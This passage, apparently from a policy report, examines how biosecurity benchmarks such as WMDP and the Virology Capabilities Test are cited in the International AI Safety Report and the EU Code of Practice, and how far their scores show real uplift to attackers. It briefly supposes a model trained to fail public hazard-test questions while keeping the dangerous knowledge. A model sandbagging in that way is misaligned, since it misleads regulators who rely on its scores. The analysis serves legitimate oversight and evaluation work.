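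Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety co-wrote the virology paper, which has no asterisk. He is also the last author of the *Remote Labor Index*, a test of how well AI can do remote work, which has one. A paper on Robin, a system for automating scientific discovery, also has an asterisk, and its authors include Laurent, who announced the successor to LAB-Bench. The marks apply to individual papers, so they do not show how Bengio and colleagues would have classified LAB-Bench.

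The rule is simple to apply and warns readers when a company is reporting on its own model, but it covers only publishers and authors. Money from the AI industry helped pay for the Virology Capabilities Test through the AI Safety Fund, and SecureBio sells licences for its tests to AI companies, but neither fact affects the asterisk. The section also cites two publications by the Frontier Model Forum, which it describes as an AI industry consortium. Neither has an asterisk, presumably because the Forum is not itself a for-profit company.

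An unmarked source is also not necessarily independent of the other sources. Justen is one of the virology paper's nine authors, so the two unmarked references that report models' test scores share an author. Seth Donoughe, another of the nine, co-wrote a proposed standard for reporting evaluations, which the section cites as support for its statement that published results vary in detail. These overlaps are not improper, since few people work on these questions, but they mean that the three unmarked references are not three separate opinions.

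### The 94% claim from one document to the next

The claim that o3 outperforms 94% of experts has appeared in several places, so its versions can be compared. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a forum post about the newly released test, gives an early version. It says that the comparison used questions within each virologist's specialty, that the experts had internet access, and that o3 answered 43.8% of the questions correctly.

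Three later documents summarise the second report for a wider audience. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) is the official press release. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities Risks and Safeguards* is a law firm's blog post, and BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a think tank's analysis.

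| Document | What it says about the result | Qualifications kept | Qualifications lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post | o3 outperforms 94% of expert virologists | Questions matched to specialties; internet access; 43.8% accuracy | None of these |
| Second report, main text | o3 can outperform 94% of "domain experts" at troubleshooting virology protocols | "One study" | Matched questions; internet access; accuracy |
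| Second report, key points of the section | "A recent model" outperformed 94% of domain experts | "One study"; substantial uncertainty about risk in practice | The same three, and the model's name |
| Second report, executive summary | No figure; models can give expert-level laboratory instructions | Difficulty of judging how far material barriers still hold attackers back | The result itself |
| PR Newswire | No figure; the biology highlight is about safeguards | Not applicable | The result itself |
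| Inside Privacy | No figure in its biology passage | Substantial uncertainty about real-world risk | The result itself |
| BISI | o3 outperforms 94% of domain experts | None from the forum post | "One study", as well as everything the main text had lost |

More detail was lost between the forum post and the report's main text than at any other step. The main text omits the information about specialties, which makes the result less impressive because a sceptical reader may suspect that SecureBio asked virologists about viruses they had never studied. It also omits o3's accuracy. "Outperform 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting" suggests a very reliable assistant, but o3 got more than half of the questions wrong.

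"Domain experts" is also vaguer than "expert virologists". In the key points, the phrase follows a sentence about knowledge relevant to developing biological weapons, so a reader could easily assume the experts are weapons specialists.

An example in the interim report shows that percentages of this kind can change with the comparison group, even if the model's answers stay the same. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 scored in about the top 10% of test-takers on a simulated bar exam, the American qualifying exam for lawyers. Its ranking was substantially lower when other researchers compared it with people who had passed at the first attempt. The 94% likewise depends on which virologists SecureBio recruited, and none of the later documents describe them.

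In the second report's main text, Bengio and colleagues write immediately after the 94% figure that "these capabilities" have led some experts to argue that AI makes weapons development somewhat easier than the internet alone does. Their source is a 2024 paper from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. That paper came out before both o3 and the virology test, so it cannot have taken o3's result into account. Bengio and colleagues may have meant AI's capabilities in general, but the order of the sentences makes the 94% look like a reason for the experts' view.

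BISI also joins two separate findings and drops the uncertainty attached to the second. Right after the 94% figure, it says that natural language interfaces make "these capabilities" accessible to people without specialist expertise. In the second report, the passage on such interfaces is about specialised software for designing molecules and proteins, which people can increasingly operate through a chatbot. Bengio and colleagues say that little research exists on how much more accessible chatbots make this software, and that the effect on risk is unclear.

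The executive summary, the part busy officials are most likely to read, omits the percentage. It reports that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make weapons. The omission was probably wise, since a summary has no room for the explanation the percentage needs.

No government document is known to repeat the 94% figure. UK AISI published a similar-looking number in its report on trends in frontier AI, where it wrote that today's systems are up to 90% better than human experts at providing troubleshooting support for laboratory experiments. That number doesn't confirm SecureBio's, because it measures how much better the systems are than experts, while SecureBio's is the share of people a model outperformed. If experts scored 40 points on a test, a model that was 90% better would score 76.

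### The second report's own cautions

Bengio and colleagues' strongest claim about tests is their suggestion that AI gives substantially more help than the internet alone, but they add that "larger studies are needed to confirm these results". This caveat applies to the benchmarks as well as to the laboratory and planning trials cited with them.

The International AI Safety Report also states that it is unclear whether current evaluations underestimate or overestimate risk, because evaluators usually test one tool at a time, while a real project might combine several AI systems from beginning to end. A chatbot that scores poorly on sequence design could do much better with specialised software, in which case its score would understate the danger. A high score could overstate it, because making a weapon also requires equipment, regulated materials and difficult physical procedures. The report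 cites *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, among other works, for the view that these barriers remain serious for novices.

The caution about the 94% means that the danger could be either smaller or larger than it looks, so an official could not use the caution alone to justify stricter or looser rules. Cautions about test scores usually suggest only that the danger may be smaller.

Evidence is also scarce because researchers who study how AI helps with weapons, or who publish what they find, may inadvertently break national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. They often measure harmless tasks instead, such as growing low-risk bacteria or synthesising medicines. Relevant data may be classified, especially when it concerns governments' use of AI.

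In one of the report's forewords, Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister for electronics and information technology, describes the world's frameworks for managing AI risk as immature, "with limited quantitative benchmarks and significant evidence gaps".

### Who reviewed the claims, and who reviewed the tests

Specialists outside the writing team commented on early drafts of the second report. A combined draft then went to the Expert Advisory Panel, senior advisers and representatives of industry and civil society. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated the panel's members. The writers considered all the comments and used those they thought appropriate.

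The panel gave technical feedback only, and neither the panel nor the report endorses any policy. Bengio is ultimately responsible for the text, and the report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. The United States is not among the countries listed as nominating panel members, although its institute had run LAB-Bench and its companies built most of the models discussed. It would be wrong to write that the British government, let alone 30 governments, had found that o3 outperforms 94% of virologists, even though the report looks like a government publication, with a British departmental number and a notice of Crown ownership.

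This kind of review can improve the report's claims before publication. A virologist on the panel might notice that "domain experts" was vague, or ask whether the evidence supported a sentence about tacit knowledge. A reviewer could also check the 94% figure against the virology paper, and object to any claim that went beyond its source.

The report's review procedure does not include any of the steps needed to review the virology test itself. A reviewer would have to read the 322 questions, check the answer key, and see whether qualified virologists agreed with it. The reviewer would also have to examine how SecureBio recruited its experts and whether the questions called for the skills an attacker would need. Adding these steps would hardly be feasible, because the virology paper is only one of the report's well over 600 references.

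Three of the virology paper's nine authors, Jasper Götting, Donoughe and Hendrycks, are among the report's informal reviewers. They were well placed to catch a misquotation of their results but could not provide an independent check on the test. The list of reviewers does not show which passages they read. Companies whose models the section discusses, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also took part in the review, as did SaferAI, SecureBio's partner in the EU consortium.

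The restrictions on the Virology Capabilities Test also meant that an ordinary reviewer would have needed approval to see the full dataset.

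## Tests in the EU Code of Practice and in recent laws

The EU's Code of Practice names none of the three tests, but one of its clauses can excuse a company from an independent evaluation based partly on its model's benchmark scores. A hazardous-knowledge test can therefore change what a company has to do in Europe.

The clause is in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. Bengio chaired one of their working groups while leading the International AI Safety Report.

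### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply only to those with "systemic risk", meaning risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and has a significant impact on the EU market, for example through harm to public health or security. When the Code of Practice's safety and security chapter came out, its chairs named o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of such models. Their statement accompanies the Future of Life Institute's web edition of the chapter, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

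The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) reprints several of the relevant provisions. The table shows where a test could be used.

| Provision | What it does | Possible role for a test |
|---|---|---|
| Article 51(1)(a) | Classifies a model as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities | The evaluation of those capabilities draws on tools "including indicators and benchmarks" |
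| Article 51(1)(b) and Annex XIII | Lets the Commission decide that another model has equivalent capabilities or impact, having regard to the annex's criteria | A score could support the decision |
| Article 51(2) | Presumes high-impact capabilities if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations | None |
| Article 55(1)(a) | Requires evaluation with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" | The developer chooses tests that fit this description |
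| Article 56 | Provides for codes of practice, which identify the systemic risks and take account of international approaches | A code could name a test |

Under Article 51, benchmarks can help decide which models the duties cover. The computing threshold probably decides most cases, because counting operations is easier than measuring capabilities. The chapter's chairs doubted that this reliance on computing would last. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. Among other remedies, they suggested that the Commission explore thresholds based on capabilities.

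If the Commission set such a threshold as a score on a named test, the test would become a formal reference point, because the score would determine whether a set of duties applied. A broad test of general ability would fit better than a virology test, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced general-purpose models.

Article 55 does not specify who will standardise the "standardised protocols". The preamble to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the Code as a possible bridge until a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard made at the Commission's request, is adopted. Until then, signing the Code is one way for a company to show that it complies with the Act, though following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the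 Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may also use other appropriate methods. Even if the Code had named the Virology Capabilities Test, a company that had not signed could still have used something else.

### What signatories have to evaluate

A signatory must analyse four specified risks for every model the chapter covers. The first is that the model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents. According to Samwald and colleagues, this includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" at any stage from the design of a weapon to its use. The three tests cover only part of this risk, so a company that ran all three would still have much of it left to evaluate. None of them has questions about radiological or nuclear weapons, and only WMDP covers chemistry. WMDP also largely omits questions about releasing pandemic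 agents.

For each risk, the company must conduct "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations". The chapter lists question-and-answer sets, benchmarks, adversarial testing, human uplift studies and simulations among its examples. Under the chapter's glossary, whatever follows the word "including" is the minimum a company must do. Samwald and colleagues called these methods "examples" instead, so a company does not have to use a benchmark here, though it must do open-ended testing.

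The glossary also defines best practice as whatever the companies that make these models accept as the best way to assess and reduce the risks, and the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". If every leading company ran WMDP and considered it the best method available, it would be best practice but not necessarily state of the art. By 2026 it was hard to call WMDP or the original LAB-Bench state of the art, though SecureBio's newer tests have a better claim.

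A less advanced method is still acceptable if it conclusively rules out the risk. The European Commission's third draft was more explicit, suggesting that a company might start with open benchmarks and follow up with more thorough work such as uplift studies. This closely resembles the American advice to start with cheap tests. The approach is less useful in Europe because cheap tests mostly rule out the risk for weaker models, and the chapter applies only to the most advanced ones.

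Before releasing a model, a company must complete a full risk assessment with rigorous evaluations. Samwald and colleagues list ways to show that evaluations are rigorous, which suit the three tests to different degrees. One is to keep test questions out of the training data and respect canary strings, which SecureBio puts in its tests. This would be harder with WMDP because anyone can download its questions. However, WMDP results are easier to reproduce, since an independent researcher can rerun the test. For a restricted test, a company could instead release the data securely to the AI Office.

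A company must also run lighter checks at intervals throughout a model's life, such as automated evaluations during training. These standards of rigour do not apply to those checks. A public question set suits them because it costs little to run repeatedly. Depending on the results, the company may have to deepen its assessment or carry out a full one.

### Why the drafters may have left tests out

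The drafters did not explain why they named no test of hazardous knowledge, but the reason probably lies in their stated principles. In the opening document of the third draft, the European Commission's experts promised to avoid "unnecessary use of proxy terms or metrics" so that companies could not easily circumvent the measures. They also removed several of the second draft's performance indicators because these were "vulnerable to specification gaming", meaning that a company could meet the letter of a target while defeating its purpose. If the code set a maximum score on a public test, a company could game it by training its model to fail those questions while leaving related dangerous knowledge in place.

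The drafters were nevertheless willing to name outside documents on other subjects:

| Subject | Document | Use in the third draft | Use in the final safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting a model from theft | RAND's security levels | Companies must meet at least level 3 "or equivalent" | RAND's report is an example of relevant guidance |
| Collecting training data from websites | An internet standard for the files that tell web crawlers which pages to avoid | Companies must follow it and "any subsequent version" | Outside the chapter's subject |

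The drafters had required a level taken from RAND's work. RAND is not a standards body, so they came close to making work like SecureBio's a named requirement. By July 2025 they had dropped the required level. The final chapter instead describes the attackers a company must defend against, such as a group roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. On the six-level scale, RAND's work moved from a named requirement to an example.

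The wording of the third draft shows how a future code could name a test without tying the code to one version. It could require "the Virology Capabilities Test or equivalent" and state that later versions also count. Officials would still have to decide which tests were equivalent.

The drafters also promised to consider standards or metrics developed by AI safety institutes. A nonprofit's test might have entered the Code this way if an institute had adopted it as a metric. US AISI had run LAB-Bench by then, but the institute had not proposed any score as a standard.

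The Commission published the second draft on 19 December 2024 and the third on 11 March 2025. Around 1,000 stakeholders took part in the working groups and company workshops, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). Supporters of a particular test therefore had several opportunities to argue for it, so the omission is unlikely to be an oversight.

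### Benchmark scores that can excuse an outside evaluation

Benchmark scores have their clearest effect in Appendix 2.2 of the final chapter. It describes when a company may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model, usually one of the company's own older models. The company judges each risk separately, so a model may qualify on CBRN risk but not on cyber attacks.

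The new model has to meet three conditions:

1. The company foresees no materially different scenario in which the new model would cause the harm in question.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on any of the relevant benchmarks, apart from a "negligible" margin of error. These benchmarks must be "light-weight" and at least state of the art.
3. The company knows of no difference between the models, for instance in capabilities or safeguards, that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

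The company must have good information about the reference model and no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The reference model must also have passed the Code's full risk assessment or have been on the market before the chapter came out. OpenAI could therefore in principle use o3 as a reference model without ever putting it through that assessment.

A model that qualifies frees the company from several duties:

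| Duty | What changes |
|---|---|
| Have independent outsiders evaluate the model | The company may skip this for the risk concerned |
| Give independent evaluators free access after release | The company need not do so for the risk concerned |
| Update the report on its most capable models every six months | The company need not do so if the model qualifies on every risk it has identified |
| Publish a summary of the report | The company need not publish one |

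The company still has to evaluate the model itself and justify its use of the clause to the AI Office. The clause mainly lets it avoid scrutiny by outsiders, so its choice of benchmarks matters a great deal.

Benchmarks are optional elsewhere in the chapter, but a company that wants this exemption needs scores for both models. The glossary does not define "light-weight", but the term presumably means quick and cheap to run, as all three nonprofit tests are. A company using the clause for CBRN risk would naturally use such tests.

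In an earlier version of this clause, in the third draft, the European Commission's experts allowed companies to reuse earlier risk analysis for models derived directly from a safe reference model, for example by further training. Companies had to compare the two models on benchmarks of "general capabilities", which would have favoured broad tests such as MMLU. The final version calls for "relevant" benchmarks instead, which makes hazardous-knowledge tests more important. It also no longer requires the new model to be derived from the reference model. This widens the exemption, although the drafters had warned that too broad a definition of similar models could open "a big loop-hole".

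### A worked example

Suppose a company compares a new model with its reference model on two tests. One has 1,273 questions, the number in the biology part of WMDP's published version. The other has 322, like the Virology Capabilities Test. The scores here are invented: the reference model gets 72% on the longer test and 44% on the shorter one. The standard errors, calculated as in the American and British joint tests, are:

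√(0.72 × 0.28 ÷ 1,273) ≈ 0.013, or about 1.3 percentage points

√(0.44 × 0.56 ÷ 322) ≈ 0.028, or about 2.8 percentage points

The new model's scores also have errors. If the two models score about the same and their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √2 times that of a single score, or about 1.8 points on the longer test and 3.9 points on the shorter one.

Samwald and colleagues do not say how large a "negligible" margin of error may be. They tell companies to allow for measurement error with "a sufficiently wide safety margin", which suggests that uncertainty should count against the new model. The table shows the highest score at which the new model could qualify under each of three readings. The second and third use a margin of two standard errors of the difference.

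| Reading of the clause | 1,273 questions, reference model at 72% | 322 questions, reference model at 44% |
|---|---|---|
| Literal: the new score may be no higher | 72% | 44% |
| Tolerant: the new score may be higher by the margin | About 75.6% | About 51.8% |
| Cautious: the new score must be lower by the margin | About 68.4% | About 36.2% |

A new model that scored 50% on the shorter test would qualify under the tolerant reading and clearly fail under the cautious one. The tolerant reading is hard to reconcile with the word "negligible", since it allows a rise of almost 8 points. In SecureBio's results on the Virology Capabilities Test, o3 and the pre-release version of GPT-5.5 were 8.2 points apart, so they would almost have counted as equal under a margin of two standard errors.

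The literal reading has a different problem because it can disqualify a new model that is only as capable as the old one. Chance would put the new model ahead on a given benchmark about half the time, leaving aside exact ties. It must score no higher on any benchmark, so with three unrelated tests it would qualify only about one time in eight (½ × ½ × ½). Companies would therefore have a reason to run as few tests as possible. Samwald and colleagues soften the rule by letting companies disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially increase risk, but a company then has to argue that this exception applies instead of relying on scores alone.

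A company can also reduce the uncertainty by comparing the models question by question. Suppose the reference model answers 142 of the 322 questions correctly and the new model answers 148. The new model is right where the reference model is wrong on 26 questions, and the reverse is true on 20. The models are both right or both wrong on all the others, so only these 46 questions separate them. The standard error of the difference is then:

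√(46 − 6² ÷ 322) ÷ 322 ≈ 0.021, or about 2.1 percentage points

This is much smaller than the 3.9 points from the cruder method. The new model's lead of six questions, or 1.9 points, is still less than one standard error, so it is weak evidence that the new model is better. Under the literal reading, the new model would fail anyway unless the AI Office accepted a 1.9-point lead as negligible.

### When both models are near the ceiling

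The clause works worst with a saturated test. Suppose the reference model scores 96% on the 1,273 questions, and most of the questions it misses are ambiguous or have a wrong answer in the key. A much more capable model might also score 96% and so meet the benchmark condition, however much more help it could give an attacker. At 96%, the standard error is only about 0.5 points, so the comparison looks more precise than it did at 72%, even though it is less useful for detecting differences in capability.

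A company could produce the same effect by choosing a measure that has reached its maximum. For example, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would tie at 100% if they were compared by the share of SecureBio's virologists they outperformed.

The main protection is that the benchmarks must be at least state of the art. The AI Office could reasonably reject a test that no longer distinguishes leading models. But the company chooses the tests, and if it wants the exemption, it has an incentive to pick one on which its reference model already did very well. Memorised answers could also help the company by raising the reference model's score.

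Other parts of the chapter limit this problem. Even when two models have equal scores, a company must consider known differences in capability, such as the new model being much better at laboratory troubleshooting. It also cannot rely on a low score that results from refusals, because Samwald and colleagues require evaluators to draw out what a model can do and to have suitable access to the version with the fewest safeguards.

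### How a test could become hard to leave out

Companies usually release new flagship models because they are more capable, so many of the models governments worry about should not qualify for the exemption. For these models, a test would gain influence more slowly, through what companies must record and report.

The company first chooses its evaluations. If it relies on a method as best practice or state of the art, it must record its reasons and show them to the AI Office on request. A familiar test is easier to justify because the company can cite published research and other companies' use of it.

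By the time it releases the model, the company must normally also give the AI Office a Model Report with all the evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks. The report explains how the company ran and scored each evaluation. It also compares the results with human baselines where applicable, which is easier to do with the Virology Capabilities Test than with WMDP. The company must supply at least five random samples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If SecureBio ran the test privately, the company would probably need SecureBio's cooperation to supply these samples.

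The AI Office can then compare reports and ask a company why it left out a test its competitors ran, especially as the glossary defines best practice by what companies accept. The company can reply that its method is better, and the chapter encourages alternatives that achieve equal or superior safety.

A new test can affect a company's obligations even after it releases a model. The company must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. Samwald and colleagues give the example of a development that materially improves evaluation methods or undermines the external validity of earlier evaluations (how far their results apply outside the test). If a nonprofit published a much better test of weapons-related skills, a company that had relied on WMDP might have to reconsider its assessment, even if no official had endorsed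 the new test.

The chapter's rules on staff also favour people who build widely used tests. Evaluation teams need technical expertise and knowledge of the risk. One suggested way to show this is to have developed a published evaluation method for that risk that is peer-reviewed or widely used. Several developers of WMDP and the Virology Capabilities Test would probably meet this description, which could help them qualify as outside evaluators. They might then prefer the tests they know best.

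External evaluators must also be financially independent of the company. SecureBio sells licences to AI companies and is paid to assess models. A small fee from one of many clients creates less dependence than a contract that keeps an organisation running, but the chapter does not specify how much income would count as dependence, so the AI Office may have to decide.

A company can go further by attaching consequences to a test score. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, based on a model's capabilities, and describe the safeguards each tier requires. A company could write that a score above 60% on the Virology Capabilities Test places a model in a higher tier. It would then have to follow that rule, or revise it and explain the change. The test would still not be a formal reference point as defined earlier, because it would be named only in the company's own document.

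### Enforcement, guidance and American state laws

The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. According to the Future of Life Institute's overview, the Commission's powers to request information, gain access to models and order recalls began on 2 August 2026. By early October 2026, it would therefore have had only about two months to develop any practice of asking companies about particular tests. A test's name is also more likely to appear in a request for information than in a public decision.

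The AI Office could also change a test's status by issuing guidance. Signatories accept that the chapter is to be read together with any such guidance, so officials could influence what counts as state of the art without amending the Code. Guidance that mentioned the Virology Capabilities Test as one suitable method would make it an example, but the test would become a formal reference point if the AI Office announced that it would reject a CBRN assessment without a score on it.

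The chapter's chairs asked the AI Office to provide continuing guidance on how to comply as the field changes. They also recommended reviewing the chapter regularly, for instance every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. A two-year cycle would be too slow for a list of named tests, which can become outdated sooner, so guidance is the more practical place to name tests if officials want to.

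Wording also matters in American state legislation on advanced AI, such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. If a law required companies to follow recognised standards, a nonprofit's test would apply only once a standards body had adopted it. If the law required them to follow industry best practice, the test could apply sooner, because it would need only wide acceptance among companies. If the law instead required a company to publish a safety plan and keep to it, the company would decide whether to name a test. A company that wrote a score on the Virology Capabilities Test into its plan would bind itself more tightly than a competitor that described its testing in general terms.

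## Whether test scores support the official claims built on them

An official who cites a test score as a sign of danger is making an argument, usually without setting out its steps. In full, it goes like this:

1. The score reflects knowledge that the model has.
2. A would-be attacker lacks this knowledge.
3. A person can get the knowledge from the model and put it to use.
4. The model therefore raises the risk of an attack.

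An official who writes that a model answers virology questions well has to establish only that the score reflects knowledge, but the claim that the model makes an attack more likely requires every step of this argument. Since mid-2025, researchers have published evidence on all the steps, and it gets weaker for later ones.

### Whether the score reflects knowledge

A multiple-choice question can give away its own answer, for instance when the correct option is the longest or the wrong ones are implausible. Researchers at UK AISI, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, measured how often this happens in WMDP's biology questions (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025, *Deep Ignorance*). They showed three language models the answer options without the questions. The models scored 50.1%, 51.4% and 54.7%, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

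All three models picked the right option on 405 of the 1,273 questions, or 31.8%. If they had guessed at random, they would all have been right on only about 20 (1,273 ÷ 4³). The best of the three, Llama 3.3, probably hadn't memorized the published test, because its training data reportedly ends in December 2023 and WMDP came out in March 2024. A person with no AI and no knowledge of biology could do nearly as well by always choosing the longest option, which scores 46%.

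An example with invented figures shows the effect on a score. Suppose 30% of a test's four-option questions give themselves away. A model that knows nothing gets all of these right and guesses on the rest:

0.30 × 100% + 0.70 × 25% = 47.5%

An official who expected an ignorant model to score 25% would conclude that this one knew about 30% of the answers.

O'Brien and colleagues dropped the 405 questions and kept the other 868 as a corrected version of the test. They also made a 1,076-question version that does not present the answer options together, but instead measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately. They needed better tests because they were training small models on text with dual-use biology material removed, and they wanted to check whether the models actually lacked that knowledge.

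| Training text | All questions | 405 giveaway questions | 868 remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Weaker filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |
| Stronger filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

These results suggest that the giveaway questions do measure some knowledge. The stronger filter cut the score on them by 24 points, compared with under 9 points on the remaining questions. A model that relied only on clues like length would have lost very little when the filter removed biology from its training data. A biologist could probably also answer some of these questions from the options alone, because only one option describes something that happens in nature. The corrected version may therefore exclude some sound questions along with the bad ones.

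The flaw barely weakens claims about leading models. Even if o1 got every giveaway question right, its score of around 87% on WMDP means it answered at least 81% of the others correctly. Claims about weaker models are less secure. Zephyr-7B beat the expert baseline with 65.5%, but it could have reached that score by getting every giveaway question right and only 49% of the others. The experts saw the same answer options, so the clues may have helped them too.

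The flaw also raises a question about the unlearning research for which WMDP was partly designed. After Li and colleagues applied their technique to Zephyr-7B, the model scored 29.3%, far less than it would have scored by picking the longest options. A model that had lost only its knowledge of biology should still have been able to use such clues. The technique may have disrupted how the model handles biology questions in general, in which case the low score overstates how much knowledge the technique removed.

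*Deep Ignorance* lists UK AISI as an affiliation for seven of its ten authors, so the paper is also evidence that British government staff have run WMDP, though on research models rather than a company's product. The paper describes WMDP as a test of factual knowledge related to biological risk that does not directly measure whether a model could help with a weapon.

Models are less able to answer the Virology Capabilities Test by ruling out wrong options, because they have to select every correct statement. However, Epoch AI points out that the problems are so specialised that they approach the limits of what experts agree on. Where competent virologists would disagree, a model can lose marks for a reasonable answer. This would make scores too low, so it does not undermine the claim that o3 outperformed most of the virologists, who were marked against the same answer key.

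The test scores mostly support official statements that need only this first step, such as the second International AI Safety Report's statement that models can provide information relevant to weapons. They also support the claim about the 94% if it is worded as a result on written questions.

### Whether attackers lack that knowledge

A model's knowledge adds to the danger only if attackers need it and do not already have it. Epoch AI considers the Virology Capabilities Test substantially more informative on this point than WMDP or LAB-Bench. Epoch's researchers thought many WMDP questions resembled quiz questions on textbook science. For LAB-Bench's protocol questions, FutureHouse put errors into published protocols and asked models to spot them. It is unclear how closely these errors resemble the ones people make in a laboratory, and an attacker could simply obtain the correct protocol.

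The virology test is designed to measure practical troubleshooting, which is the best reply to the criticism that such tests only measure what anyone can look up. Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own fields, even with internet access. An untrained attacker would presumably do worse, so the test probably measures something that such attackers lack.

It is harder to show that people need these answers to succeed in the lab. The virologists who got most of the questions wrong are working scientists who presumably solve such problems by trial and error or by asking a colleague. Someone else without the answers might also succeed eventually, although a model that supplied the answers could save them a great deal of time.

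All three tests also leave out obstacles that sceptics consider decisive, including hands-on tacit knowledge and access to a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to set up without attracting attention. Epoch AI thinks the objection about hands-on skill is somewhat overstated, because expert virologists do not seem to rank it far above other obstacles. It also notes the counterargument that quite a lot of people already have access to a laboratory.

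Another gap is that, according to RAND, few benchmarks examine whether AI agents (models that can carry out tasks with software) can choose and run specialised tools for tasks such as designing proteins. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, tested seven agents and found that they could manage the initial steps. This ability could lower the expertise an attacker needs, but none of the three nonprofit tests would detect it, though SecureBio's newer ABLE test comes closer to doing so.

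RAND has also published a paper that disagrees with the sceptics. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments wrongly assume that making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge, and that inadequate benchmarks can create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive, and past efforts to document the steps for producing infectious viruses. The explosives example is suggestive but limited, because an explosive is not alive and does not have to be kept free of contamination for weeks.

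Brent and McKelvey criticise benchmarks, as do the sceptics, but their arguments favour different ones. If hands-on skill is the main obstacle, a novice using a model with a perfect score on the Virology Capabilities Test would still be well short of a weapon. If clear written instructions are enough, factual tests like WMDP are more relevant than they look, and the virology test's emphasis on tacit knowledge matters less. Officials who prefer the virology test because it covers tacit knowledge are therefore taking a side in this dispute, even if unintentionally.

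Bengio and colleagues wrote in the second International AI Safety Report that models can supply some tacit knowledge. The test scores support this claim if it refers only to the tacit knowledge that people can put into words or recognise in a picture. None of the three tests can support a stronger claim that models now give attackers the expertise they lack.

### Whether a novice can use the knowledge in a laboratory

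The best evidence on this step comes from a randomised trial. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people in the Boston area with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

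Hong and colleagues chose the models partly for their scores on the Virology Capabilities Test and on LAB-Bench's protocol and cloning questions, as reported by Justen. The trial is therefore close to a direct check of whether high scores on these tests carry over to laboratory work. The models' safety classifiers were also switched off, so refusals were less likely to hide what the models could do.

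The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). A difference of one person is no reason to think that AI made novices worse. But the result also shows no sign of the large benefit that might have been expected from the models' test scores.

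The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. People with AI also got further through the procedures, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

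Because so few people finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues combined the results in a statistical model after the trial. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. They estimated an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all.

Small gains can multiply over a long project. If AI independently multiplied the success rate by 1.4 on each of three necessary tasks, the chance of completing all three would be about 2.7 times as high (1.4³). The trial does not support an effect that large. Its estimate for the three core tasks together was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Success on the tasks is not independent, because the same capable people tend to do well on all of them.

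How people used the models helps explain the result. In the DNA assembly task, models frequently suggested wrong sequences and materials. The year before, US AISI had found that o1 performed at about expert level on LAB-Bench's cloning questions, yet novices using newer models struggled with the real work. Novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, although troubleshooting from images is a large part of the Virology Capabilities Test. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

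The trial does not prove that AI gives novices no help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

The trial could also overstate or understate what a real attacker could do. The organisers made the work easier than it would be for an attacker by supplying the laboratory and materials, simplifying some of the work, and letting people attempt the tasks separately. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks, and the participants had only four hours of training in using AI. The models date from mid-2025, and no comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models is known. Hong and colleagues advise against treating their result as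 an estimate of the worst case.

### Uplift on written and computer-based tasks

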